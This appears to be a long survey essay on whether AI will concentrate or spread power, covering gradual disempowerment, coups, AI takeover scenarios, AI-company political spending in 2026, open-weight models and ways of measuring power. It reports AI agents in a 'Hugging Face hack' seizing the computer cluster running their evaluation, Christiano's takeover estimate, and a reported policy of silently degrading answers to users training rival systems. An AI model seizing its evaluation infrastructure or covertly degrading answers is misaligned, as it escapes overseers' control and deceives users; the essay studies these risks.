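Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a basic income. This protects people from poverty, but they lose what economic leverage they had when the government needed their taxes, and the government could threaten to cut their payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this *shifting the burden*, because people's economic security now depends on the state staying aligned with them.

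The same incentives also act on all three systems. Companies want profits, states fear falling behind rivals, and many individuals enjoy the company of an AI system. These choices can push in the same direction without anyone coordinating them.

These mechanisms make it plausible that losses would spread, but the outcome depends on how large a further loss each one causes. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on some scale, and each loss causes another half as large. The total, 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, approaches 20. If each loss causes another 90% as large, the total approaches 100. The process continues until nothing is left only if each loss causes another at least as large. Some effects also work in the opposite direction, such as dismissed workers voting for stricter rules.

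### How the arguments relate

Hadshar sorts such scenarios by whether humans or AI systems end up with concentrated power, and by whether they seek that power or gain it through emergent forces that no one directs. The works discussed so far cover all the combinations except AI systems that seek power. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) present a recent case for that scenario in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

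The case comes from three lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. One of his examples is the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents weren't aiming for a full takeover.

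| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| By seeking it | AI-enabled coups, as in Davidson and colleagues | AI takeover, as in Christiano and Wiblin |
| Through emergent forces | The intelligence curse, as in Drago and Laine | Gradual disempowerment, as in Kulveit and colleagues |

Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and expects most real cases to mix power-seeking with emergent forces. For example, market forces might make a company dominant, and its chief executive might then decide to exploit that position. She also thinks that whether concentration is deliberate or emergent matters more than whether it is sudden or gradual. An elected leader can seize power slowly, by weakening courts and elections over years, and an unplanned loss of influence could happen quickly.

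The grid also helps show what technical work on AI could achieve. If developers could make AI systems reliably follow instructions, an AI takeover would become much less likely. But someone planning a coup also needs an AI workforce that reliably follows instructions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliability would not stop gradual disempowerment either, because every system could do what its user asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want.

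### A 23% estimate

The November post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold should therefore put the chance that they hold and power becomes this concentrated at about 12% (0.5 × 0.23).

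Most of the 23% involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led by company leaders total about 8%. nonplus puts them this low mainly because officials in the company's home country could see the threat coming and block it. In the dispute described earlier, the Department of War excluded Anthropic from its systems, though a company with superintelligence would be much harder to exclude.

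To build the estimate, nonplus gave each route a probability by combining gut estimates with a simple model. The model's inputs are also gut estimates, about narrower questions. Such a model can make judgements consistent with one another, but it cannot make them more accurate than its inputs.

Small differences in the inputs can also have large effects, which is a good reason for the wide ranges that nonplus reports. Suppose a route consists of five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The whole route then has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With 60% per step it falls to 8%, and with 80% it rises to 33%. Few people could defend choosing 70% rather than 60% for a step such as "the legislature reacts too late", but making that choice at every step more than doubles the result.

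The ranking of routes is more informative than the total because it follows from a claim researchers can investigate, namely that governments would notice a company's growing power and could stop it. The total also covers only part of the grid. A world run by 10,000 wealthy owners of AI companies would not count towards the 23%, even if everyone else had lost all political influence.

### Objections about votes and property

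Pensioners are a reason to doubt that people whose labour isn't valuable will lose power. Most have stopped working, but they vote, own homes and draw incomes, and politicians compete for their support. Perhaps everyone would keep their political influence if they lived like pensioners.

Supporters of the leverage argument could answer that pensioners live among workers, whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. Kulveit and colleagues add that legal rights offer limited protection. States have seized property and revoked rights before, sometimes within a few years. People could also keep the right to vote while their votes lost much of their effect, if politicians relied on AI systems to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones.

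Hadshar told 80,000 Hours about a similar scenario, in which the United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

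Two commenters on *Sense making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's notes, disagree about whether a rich society would provide for people it no longer needed. One thinks democracy exists mainly because states needed skilled workers and soldiers. Without that need, this commenter argues, nobody with enough power to introduce a basic income would have an interest in doing so. The other agrees that this explains how democracies arose, but doubts that it applies when there is enough wealth to make everyone somewhat rich.

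The second commenter has a good point, since a ruler who can provide for everyone at little cost needs only a weak reason to do it. Hadshar counters that rich countries let people in poor countries starve even though they could prevent it cheaply. The comparison is imperfect because people in poor countries have never had a vote in rich ones. But generous payments would address only poverty, because people could be comfortable and still have no say in how they are governed.

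### Objections about rivals

Courts, generals, competing companies and foreign governments would also have strong reasons to resist, because they all stand to lose if a small group takes control. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked why existing *checks* would not prevent such a takeover. Checks are the laws, elections, rival actors and shared information that limit what a powerful actor can do.

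Hadshar's main answer is that people may not understand in time what is happening. Technology might change too fast for them to follow, or powerful actors might deliberately spread confusion. AI systems with no good way to report wrongdoing might also have replaced the officials who would have objected. Davidson and colleagues would add that secret loyalties are hard to detect, so rivals might learn of a plot only after it had succeeded.

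These replies show how checks could fail, but each depends on a condition that may not hold. Confusion might hamper the plotters too, and a rival with equally capable AI could use that AI to look for hidden loyalties. The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose assume that rivals can defend themselves with AI, since sharing frontier models widely would not help otherwise.

Rivalry is part of the cause of gradual disempowerment. If one company replaces its staff with AI, its competitors may have to do the same to survive, and Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure between states. Giving more actors access to powerful AI might therefore make a coup less likely but speed up the general loss of leverage. A policymaker would need to know which danger was greater before deciding to widen access.

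Rivals, voters or worried governments might also slow AI development. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that these scenarios all assume, explicitly or not, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Kulveit and colleagues respond to hopes of coordinated resistance by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Such influence would make a lasting halt harder to achieve, but would not rule it out.

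### The premises that need evidence

All the arguments about lost leverage require AI to replace people almost completely in the work that gives them power. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Hadshar and Kulveit et al. expect AI to differ because it could also do the tasks that workers would move to. To test this, researchers would need to identify the jobs whose workers could stop a government or an army by refusing to cooperate, then measure how much of each job AI can do. This includes testing whether rulers can manage without soldiers and officials.

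The arguments of Kulveit and colleagues and of Drago and Laine also hold only if political power depends on the value of people's labour. The history of rentier states is relevant evidence, but so are groups that kept their rights after their work lost value. If people generally need leverage to win rights but not to keep them, these arguments are much weaker for existing democracies than for autocracies.

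A small group could use exclusive access to advanced AI to stage a coup only if it stayed ahead for long enough to act. How long that is depends on how the group would seize power, since a plan that takes three years will fail if competitors catch up within six months. Researchers would therefore have to compare how long leads in AI last with how long it takes to turn better AI into control of a government.

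The least studied premise may be that losses in one system cause large losses in the others. Researchers could study groups that suddenly lost economic importance and record whether each group then lost political influence or used its votes to win compensation. They would have to include groups that recovered, because studying only those that declined would make it look as if every loss led to another.

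## The case against the power AI companies already have

The arguments about coups and lost leverage mostly concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. Critics of the technology industry think the power AI companies have now is the more urgent problem. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute complains that people spend too much time judging individual products and "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". It argues that they should instead ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

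In *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair* (2020), the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri had already proposed a similar change of question. She argued that "fair" and "good" are vague enough to fit any AI system, and suggested asking how a system shifts power. Suppose a police force uses face recognition that misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than others. If the developer corrects the errors, the system becomes fairer, but the police can also track everyone more reliably, which a fairness test would not measure. Kalluri also thinks that researchers overwhelmingly work on giving decision makers accurate information, and that very few help the people a system is used to judge to investigate it, contest it or get rid of it.

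### Who chooses what AI systems pursue

The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, turns this concern into an argument about ownership:

1. An AI system maximises some measurable objective, such as the time people spend on a social media feed.
2. People want different objectives, so any choice of objective creates winners and losers.
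3. Whoever controls the inputs to AI chooses the objective. Kasy calls these inputs the *means of prediction*: data, compute, expertise and energy.
4. A small number of companies control the inputs.
5. Those companies therefore decide whose interests AI serves.

One of his examples is software that screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. The software may work exactly as its owner intended, so better engineering would not remove the objection to it.

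Kasy supports the fourth premise with *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's errors to its size and training data. He cites one from researchers at Google DeepMind, which has the form

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is error that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. Halving the second term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters (2 to the power 1/0.34), and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. Training compute grows roughly with N × D, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much compute. Kasy argues that this race for scale has made it impossible for non-commercial groups to compete.

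The third premise is weaker. Nvidia sells chips and utilities sell electricity without choosing what their customers' models maximise, so control of an input gives control of the objective only if the owner can attach conditions to the input's use. A legislature can also forbid an objective, such as screening out union supporters, without owning any data centres.

Kasy argues that giving people property rights over their own data would not solve the problem. Suppose an insurer learns from volunteers' health records which publicly visible traits predict a disease. It can do this without revealing anything about any one volunteer. It can then refuse cover to everyone with those traits, including people who never shared their records. Kasy therefore wants the people affected to decide together, for example through randomly selected panels that work like juries.

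In a review of Kasy's book, the labour economist David Autor (2026) considers the obvious objection that AI needs no more political theory than any other product, since companies use data, energy and expertise to make countless products and consumers reject the ones they dislike. Kasy answers with an analogy to enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property, which made large landowners richer and small farmers poorer. AI companies have similarly trained their models on decades of writing, pictures and code that people put online without payment. The originals are still there, but Autor thinks that matters little if the models displace their creators. He also notes that Kasy never fully addresses whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general.

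In *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026), the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz makes the general argument that technology creates market power, which competition between technologies does not remove. If a rival overtook Nvidia, for instance, the monopoly profits might go to the rival. He argues that this private power produces political inequality, which weakens democracy. According to New Money Review's *We have to choose between free market capitalism and democracy* (2026), Kurz wants governments to tax monopoly profits and thinks twentieth-century competition law cannot deal with technology firms.

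AI may explain only part of the problem. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Paul Krugman (2026) writes that AI's destructive effects would probably have been limited in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had strongly progressive taxes and robust regulation. If he is right, much of the harm comes from policies that governments adopted before the current AI boom.

### Infrastructure, research and rules

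AI companies already have leverage over customers who would struggle to leave. AI Now gives the example of cloud companies that automatically added AI features to business software and raised the price. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that such decisions amount to a kind of government once hospitals, banks and public offices depend on the same few models. He points out that the European Union leads the world in regulating digital markets but still relies on outside providers for its core AI infrastructure.

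AI Now also called this power "vastly inflated", because in 2025 it saw a bubble with no profitable use of the technology in sight. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. By September 2026 each was worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A high valuation makes it easier for a company to raise money, though it does not prove that the company makes a profit.

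Companies also employ many of the people who might otherwise scrutinise them. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry researchers co-wrote 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020, compared with 22% in 2000. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

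These figures show where the researchers and the models are, but not whether the findings favour the companies. An industry laboratory may publish results that embarrass its owner, and a university group may avoid a topic because it needs the company's permission to study the model. Better evidence would come from comparing what researchers choose to study and what they find before and after they take a company's money.

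Influence over the law is harder still to establish. A non-profit affiliate of the best-funded industry group in the 2026 elections urged Congress to override state AI laws, as the White House had proposed in March, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but compliance is voluntary.

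Critics could read the accord as proof that the companies talked the government out of real regulation, but the accord would look the same if the president had never wanted binding rules. Distinguishing the two explanations would require earlier drafts, or testimony about what officials were ready to demand before the companies objected.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Political spending is better documented. In the United States, a *super PAC* is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to the Campaign Legal Center, AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors before the November 2026 midterms. Meta separately announced $65 million for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to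 elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The money went to two opposed camps. One wants a single, lighter set of national rules, and the other wants stronger safeguards and a continuing role for the states. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's count of their spending on congressional candidates up to 20 October:

| | Lighter national rules | Stronger safeguards |
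|---|---|---|
| Best-known network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Prominent backers | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | about $8 million | $6.9 million |

CNBC's overall total, about $78.5 million, is higher than the sum of these figures. All independent groups had spent $3.1 billion on congressional races by 24 October, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections*, so even CNBC's total is only around 2.5% of that. About three-quarters of the AI money went into primaries, where parties choose their candidates and total spending is lower.

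The same page puts Elon Musk's political contributions at $446 million, more than five times CNBC's total for the AI groups. Musk controls xAI, but he also has interests in rockets, cars and social media. The decision whether to include him affects any total for "AI industry spending" more than any other decision about what to count.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him in the primary. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million to support him, and he lost 39% to 35%.

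### Did the money buy influence?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still deny that they show power over outcomes, because spending is a resource. The side that spent more on the Bores race lost it. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races also lost in November, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Dozens of its other candidates won, but the network had put most of its money behind people who already expected to win. Counting those victories as influence would repeat the chameleon problem in Dahl's Senate ranking.

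The advertisements are also weak evidence that the industry changed anyone's mind about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Kolina Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Democrat in Utah as someone who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future had planned to talk about whatever mattered to voters, even if that meant never mentioning AI.

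The critics' best reply is that the spending is meant to influence legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" them into not "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. This is what Bachrach and Baratz called the second face of power, the ability to keep issues off the agenda, and it would be most effective when it stopped bills from being introduced at all. It does not require much spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election, and legislators who remember Bores know that it could fund a similar campaign against them.

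Intimidation is a reasonable hypothesis, but so far the evidence for it is mostly the critics' interpretation of the network's motives. If the hypothesis is correct, legislators who fear a primary challenge should have become less willing to sponsor AI bills than colleagues with safe nominations after the network started in August 2025.

Public hostility may also limit what the money can do. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Matt Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules. OpenAI's staff also had some effect. Brockman and his wife cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after employees criticised them, according to Newmoney's *Γιατί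 το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, a Greek article drawing on MarketWatch.

The cryptocurrency industry had more success with the same strategy in 2024, when its super PAC spent nearly $200 million and helped make Washington friendlier to the industry. One critic quoted in the article thinks it did better because most people rarely encounter cryptocurrency, whereas they worry about AI taking their jobs and data centres raising their bills. If so, AI companies will probably have less influence over data centres than over technical questions that few voters follow, such as who is liable for an agent's mistakes.

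### When governments overrule companies

Another objection is that companies lose when a government seriously opposes them. The Department of War excluded Anthropic from its systems, US courts found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and local campaigns led to pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. AI Now itself cites the Google and data-centre cases as proof that people can resist. In *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, Kurz (2024) credits the reforms of Theodore and Franklin Roosevelt with breaking the power of an earlier American oligarchy.

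These cases show that governments can check AI companies. But a company can lose to a ministry and still dictate terms to its customers. Governments also have to want to intervene. Fortunato argues that large technology firms and populist leaders both see regulators and independent courts as obstacles, so a government may weaken the institutions that would otherwise restrain the firms. And the public doesn't necessarily gain when the state wins. The Department of War, for example, was trying to remove limits on surveillance that Anthropic was trying to keep.

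### When power over others is justified

That dispute is hard to judge if the only question is which side had more power. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Power and AI: Nature and Justification* (2022), starts from the view that power over people always needs justifying, because it can threaten their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves. He then asks about three things:

- **To what end?** The power should serve purposes that are worth pursuing.
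- **How?** Whoever holds it should follow fair procedures, with limits and ways to contest a decision.
- **Who?** The holder should have the right to exercise it, and a good purpose does not supply that right.

Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans does well on the first question. It is doubtful on the third, since voters never gave the company authority to set limits for the government. The department has a better claim to that authority, but this does not make mass surveillance a good purpose or excuse the department from following fair procedures.

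Lazar's questions also make the critics' proposals easier to compare. An outside auditor, as in the White House accord, can improve how a company uses its power but doesn't change who holds it. Kasy's main concern is who holds the power, so he could object to the accord even if every company obeyed it. His citizen panels would give the people affected a say, but a panel could still choose a harmful objective, for instance by voting to let insurers refuse to cover a sick minority so that everyone else pays less.

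## The case that AI will spread power or change it slowly

Arguments about future coups and arguments about today's AI companies both assume that whoever has the best AI can turn it into power over other people. Some researchers doubt this because they expect institutions to absorb AI slowly. Others expect cheap AI to strengthen people, firms and countries that have little power now, and still others expect governments and rivals to stop anyone who gains a lead. Writers often treat these claims as one, but any of them could be true without the others. For example, AI could spread slowly and still eventually leave a few companies in charge.

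| Claim | What it predicts | What the concentration arguments predict |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions absorb AI slowly | A lead of a few months gives little power | A short lead may be decisive |
| Cheap AI strengthens the weak | People and firms with few resources close the gap | Owners of AI systems and chips pull further away |
| States and rivals check the leader | Others act before the leader can use its advantage | Others notice too late, or depend on the leader too much to act |

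### Slow change through institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They divide the path from research to social change into four stages. In a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Developers train a language model, a company builds a code editor on it, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people adapt to a world in which software is extremely personalised.

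Progress at the first stage can be fast, but each later stage has its own limits on its speed. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell. Kapoor and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Once a product is reliable enough, customers still have to change how they work, and regulators may have to change the rules. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost.

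If adoption is slow, a short lead in AI gives a country little advantage. Suppose two countries each take 20 years to adopt a new system throughout their economies, at a steady pace, and one starts six months earlier. While both are adopting it, the first country is only 2.5 percentage points ahead. If adoption took one year, it would be 50 points ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan apply this reasoning to US export controls on chips, which they think can delay China by no more than a few months.

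Kapoor and Narayanan also expect people to stay in charge, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI systems. They think organisations would not trust a system with important decisions until it had worked reliably on less important ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control, because firms that insisted on human oversight would lose out to competitors. Kapoor and Narayanan do list concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the dangers of AI as a normal technology, but they argue that deployment takes long enough for voters, courts and regulators to intervene.

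Radiology is a good example for their side. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. By June 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. This is one employer, and it may have needed more radiologists because it was scanning more patients.

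The figures on adoption look worse for those who expect slow change. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing fast adoption, but the larger problem is that the survey counts an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email the same as one whose whole department has reorganised around AI. The *Guide* notes that hardly anyone used "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, until GPT-5 began selecting them automatically, nearly a year after such models were released.

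Economic statistics cannot yet show whether AI will change the economy slowly. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that GDP growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says this pattern fits both slow adoption and the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which firms gain little while they reorganise around a technology and a great deal afterwards.

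The same review sets out the best reason to expect a break with history. Unlike electric motors, which could not install themselves, an advanced AI system might learn a company's routines on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the important limits lie outside the technology, so even AI that improves its own design could not remove them. An AI medical researcher, for instance, would still need permission to experiment on people. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, replies that AI may differ from earlier technologies even if the changes it brings are gradual at first. That is correct, so the case for slow change depends on how well the outside limits hold when ignoring them becomes very profitable.

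The *Guide* again predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions. An AI system that won debates would not refute the second, because people can change their minds without acting against their own interests. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole framework.

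Slow adoption protects people less against a coup than against a gradual loss of leverage, which requires AI to replace workers across the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They have hackers and terrorists in mind, but a general plotting a coup would also need AI only in a few units and ministries, though slow military procurement might delay him. Their 2025 essay arguing that a lead of months matters little does not cover military AI.

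### Cheap AI for people with little power

People who hope AI will strengthen the weak point first to its falling price. One of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. By 2024 a better model, GPT-4o mini, cost 15 cents per million, over 99% less.

*Technohybridism* (2026) describes one way AI could shift power. Complaints, applications and official letters call for a kind of language that some people never learn, and a language model can supply it. Suppose a tenant's own letter gets a landlord to fix the heating 10% of the time, and a letter drafted with AI does so 40% of the time. By Dahl's measure, AI has added 0.3 to the tenant's power over that decision. But the gain may not last once every tenant sends a polished letter, because landlords may stop treating polish as a sign that the tenant might sue, and they can use AI to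 write their refusals. Tenants would then have more *power to* write letters but no more *power over* landlords than before. Researchers could test whether the gain lasts by tracking how often complaints succeed as AI use spreads.

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, found that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, so the agents may have copied one. The researchers still see growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. A small firm that knows exactly what it wants could gain a lot from this, but the $916.92 doesn't include the cost of the expertise needed to write the prompt and check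 the result.

The case for optimism is weaker so far for poorer countries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* finds that adoption differs between regions, as it did with earlier technologies. Electricity, for example, took over 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households.

Cheap AI also spreads power only if customers, rather than developers, keep most of the benefit. In 2025 the economist Jason Furman called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive". That December, the economics blogger Noah Smith wondered whether AI would resemble airlines, which are vital to the economy but earn thin profits. In his 2026 Noahpinion post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he considers that outcome much less likely. Programming agents were bringing in a great deal of money, and OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have left Meta and xAI behind, though companies can lose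 such leads.

Smith's main reason is that some customers use AI against an opponent. A bakery loses nothing by writing its advertisements with last year's cheap model, but a bank whose attackers have the best available model needs one about as good, whatever it costs. Smith expects the same in litigation, financial trading and competitive advertising. If he is right, cheap AI will help people do ordinary work much more than it will help them beat richer opponents.

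### Open models and open research

Supporters of open-weight models want to prevent a few sellers from controlling access. CNAS's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023) reported that AI had spread easily until developers turned to very large models, which began to concentrate it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), advocates were promoting open-weight models as a way to speed up innovation and reduce market concentration.

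An open-weight model limits what the seller of a closed model can charge. Suppose a closed model is worth $100 a month to a firm, while an open-weight model is worth $80 and costs $10 to run. The firm can gain $70 from the open model, so it will pay at most $30 for the closed one. Without the open model, it might pay almost $100. The open model also limits the seller's other demands, such as restrictions on use. These limits weaken as open models fall further behind closed ones.

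The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), is more concerned about who can do research. He describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a rival system. The company withdrew the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks it should never have assumed the decision was its to make. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory. He rejects "openness at all costs", so his proposal does not require publishing every model.

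Konwinski's precedent is the internet. Telecom and computing companies could have turned it into a closed system, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. The comparison is less encouraging about cost. Almost anyone could afford to put up a web page, but he puts the cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions and concedes that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Openness online has also needed legal support, such as the European Union's Open Internet Rules. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) is an address marking their tenth anniversary.

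The usual reply is that a free model still needs expensive hardware. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes compute as the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, an input that can be kept from others. It adds that TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, relies on machines from a single company, ASML. Suppose a university and a cloud company download the same open-weight model. If the university can run 100 copies and the cloud company can run a million, the company has 10,000 times as many equally good AI workers.

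Open-weight models can help to expose abuses and limit prices, because some uses need little hardware. A university needs few chips to look for hidden loyalties in a published model, and a hospital may need few to avoid depending on one supplier. Open-weight models offer much less protection against an actor that can run an enormous AI workforce. Control of hardware is also imperfect, and Nvidia chips have reportedly been smuggled to China on a large scale.

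### Governments and rivals as checks

If one company pulls far ahead, governments can regulate it or take it over, and rivals can copy its methods. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay claims that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says states will inevitably take control of frontier AI on security grounds, because states are powerful and the risks are real.

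The Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic is some evidence that a state can restrain companies, but the voluntary White House accord suggests that it may choose not to.

When a state steps in, it may become the dominant actor itself. Leicht warns that state intervention could entrench power and leave intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" in control of frontier AI. He wants security measures that also distribute some of the power.

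Rival states may not solve this problem. The United States checked Soviet power abroad for four decades, but that did not give Soviet citizens free elections. Two governments with equally capable AI could likewise check each other's power abroad while each dominated its own population. An autocrat might misread his own society and waste his advantage, but his rivals could not count on that.

Researchers could test whether checks on power work by collecting cases in which one developer or state gained a clear lead in AI, and recording who responded, how long the response took and who held authority afterwards. If a ministry broke a company's dominance and took over its systems, that would be evidence that leaders meet resistance, but not that resistance spreads power.

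### When wider access helps attackers

Even if wide access to AI prevents domination, it raises the chance that someone will use AI to do harm. Suppose one in 100,000 of those with access to an AI system would use it to attack hospitals. If ten companies have access, the chance that any of them would attack is about 1 in 10,000, but if a million people have access, about ten of them would. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI-assisted hacking will put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

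The risk of such attacks is also an argument for central control. In the Knight essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify rules that keep private companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. They argue that a government would have to go further. Because the core techniques are widely known, it would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit access to capable models over the internet to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They call this strategy brittle because a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it and leave society unprepared.

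They prefer *resilience*, by which they mean the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. For years, such tools have worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they recommend tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

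The software precedent applies best where defenders can act quickly. A large technology company can fix a flaw within days, but a small hospital may have nobody to install the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption suggests that defences will take years to reach such places, while attackers don't have to wait. They admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and that governments have invested too little in resilience since then.

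Whether defences are keeping up is hard to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, write the difference as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is society's capacity to monitor and stop them. Neither has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate G yet. Researchers could start with narrower comparisons, such as how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw versus how long hospitals take to fix it.

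Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2025 that restricting AI conflicts with encouraging open models. Restricting AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would increase market concentration. Encouraging open models would make society more resilient, but it might release a system that nobody could control. Limiting AI to a few companies does not remove that danger, since the agents in the Hugging Face hack belonged to OpenAI.

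A partial compromise is to give defenders access first. In 2026 Anthropic delayed the wide release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to search critical systems for flaws before attackers could use the model. This gives defenders time, but it also means a company decides which hospitals, banks and governments get protection first. Konwinski objects to private companies making such decisions. If a government made them instead, it would gain some of the control over AI that Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid.

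## Measuring power with data on countries, companies and institutions

People disagree about whether AI will concentrate power or spread it over the next ten years. To find out who is right, researchers need measures they can apply now and repeat later. Political scientists have measured the power of countries for decades, economists have measured the dominance of companies, and V-Dem has measured the strength of institutions. A measure of AI's effects could draw on all of these, but it would also have their problems.

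David Baldwin warns against the two errors mentioned earlier, counting resources as if they were power and reducing power to a single number. He also warns against starting with an incomplete concept of power, as researchers would if they studied only open disputes.

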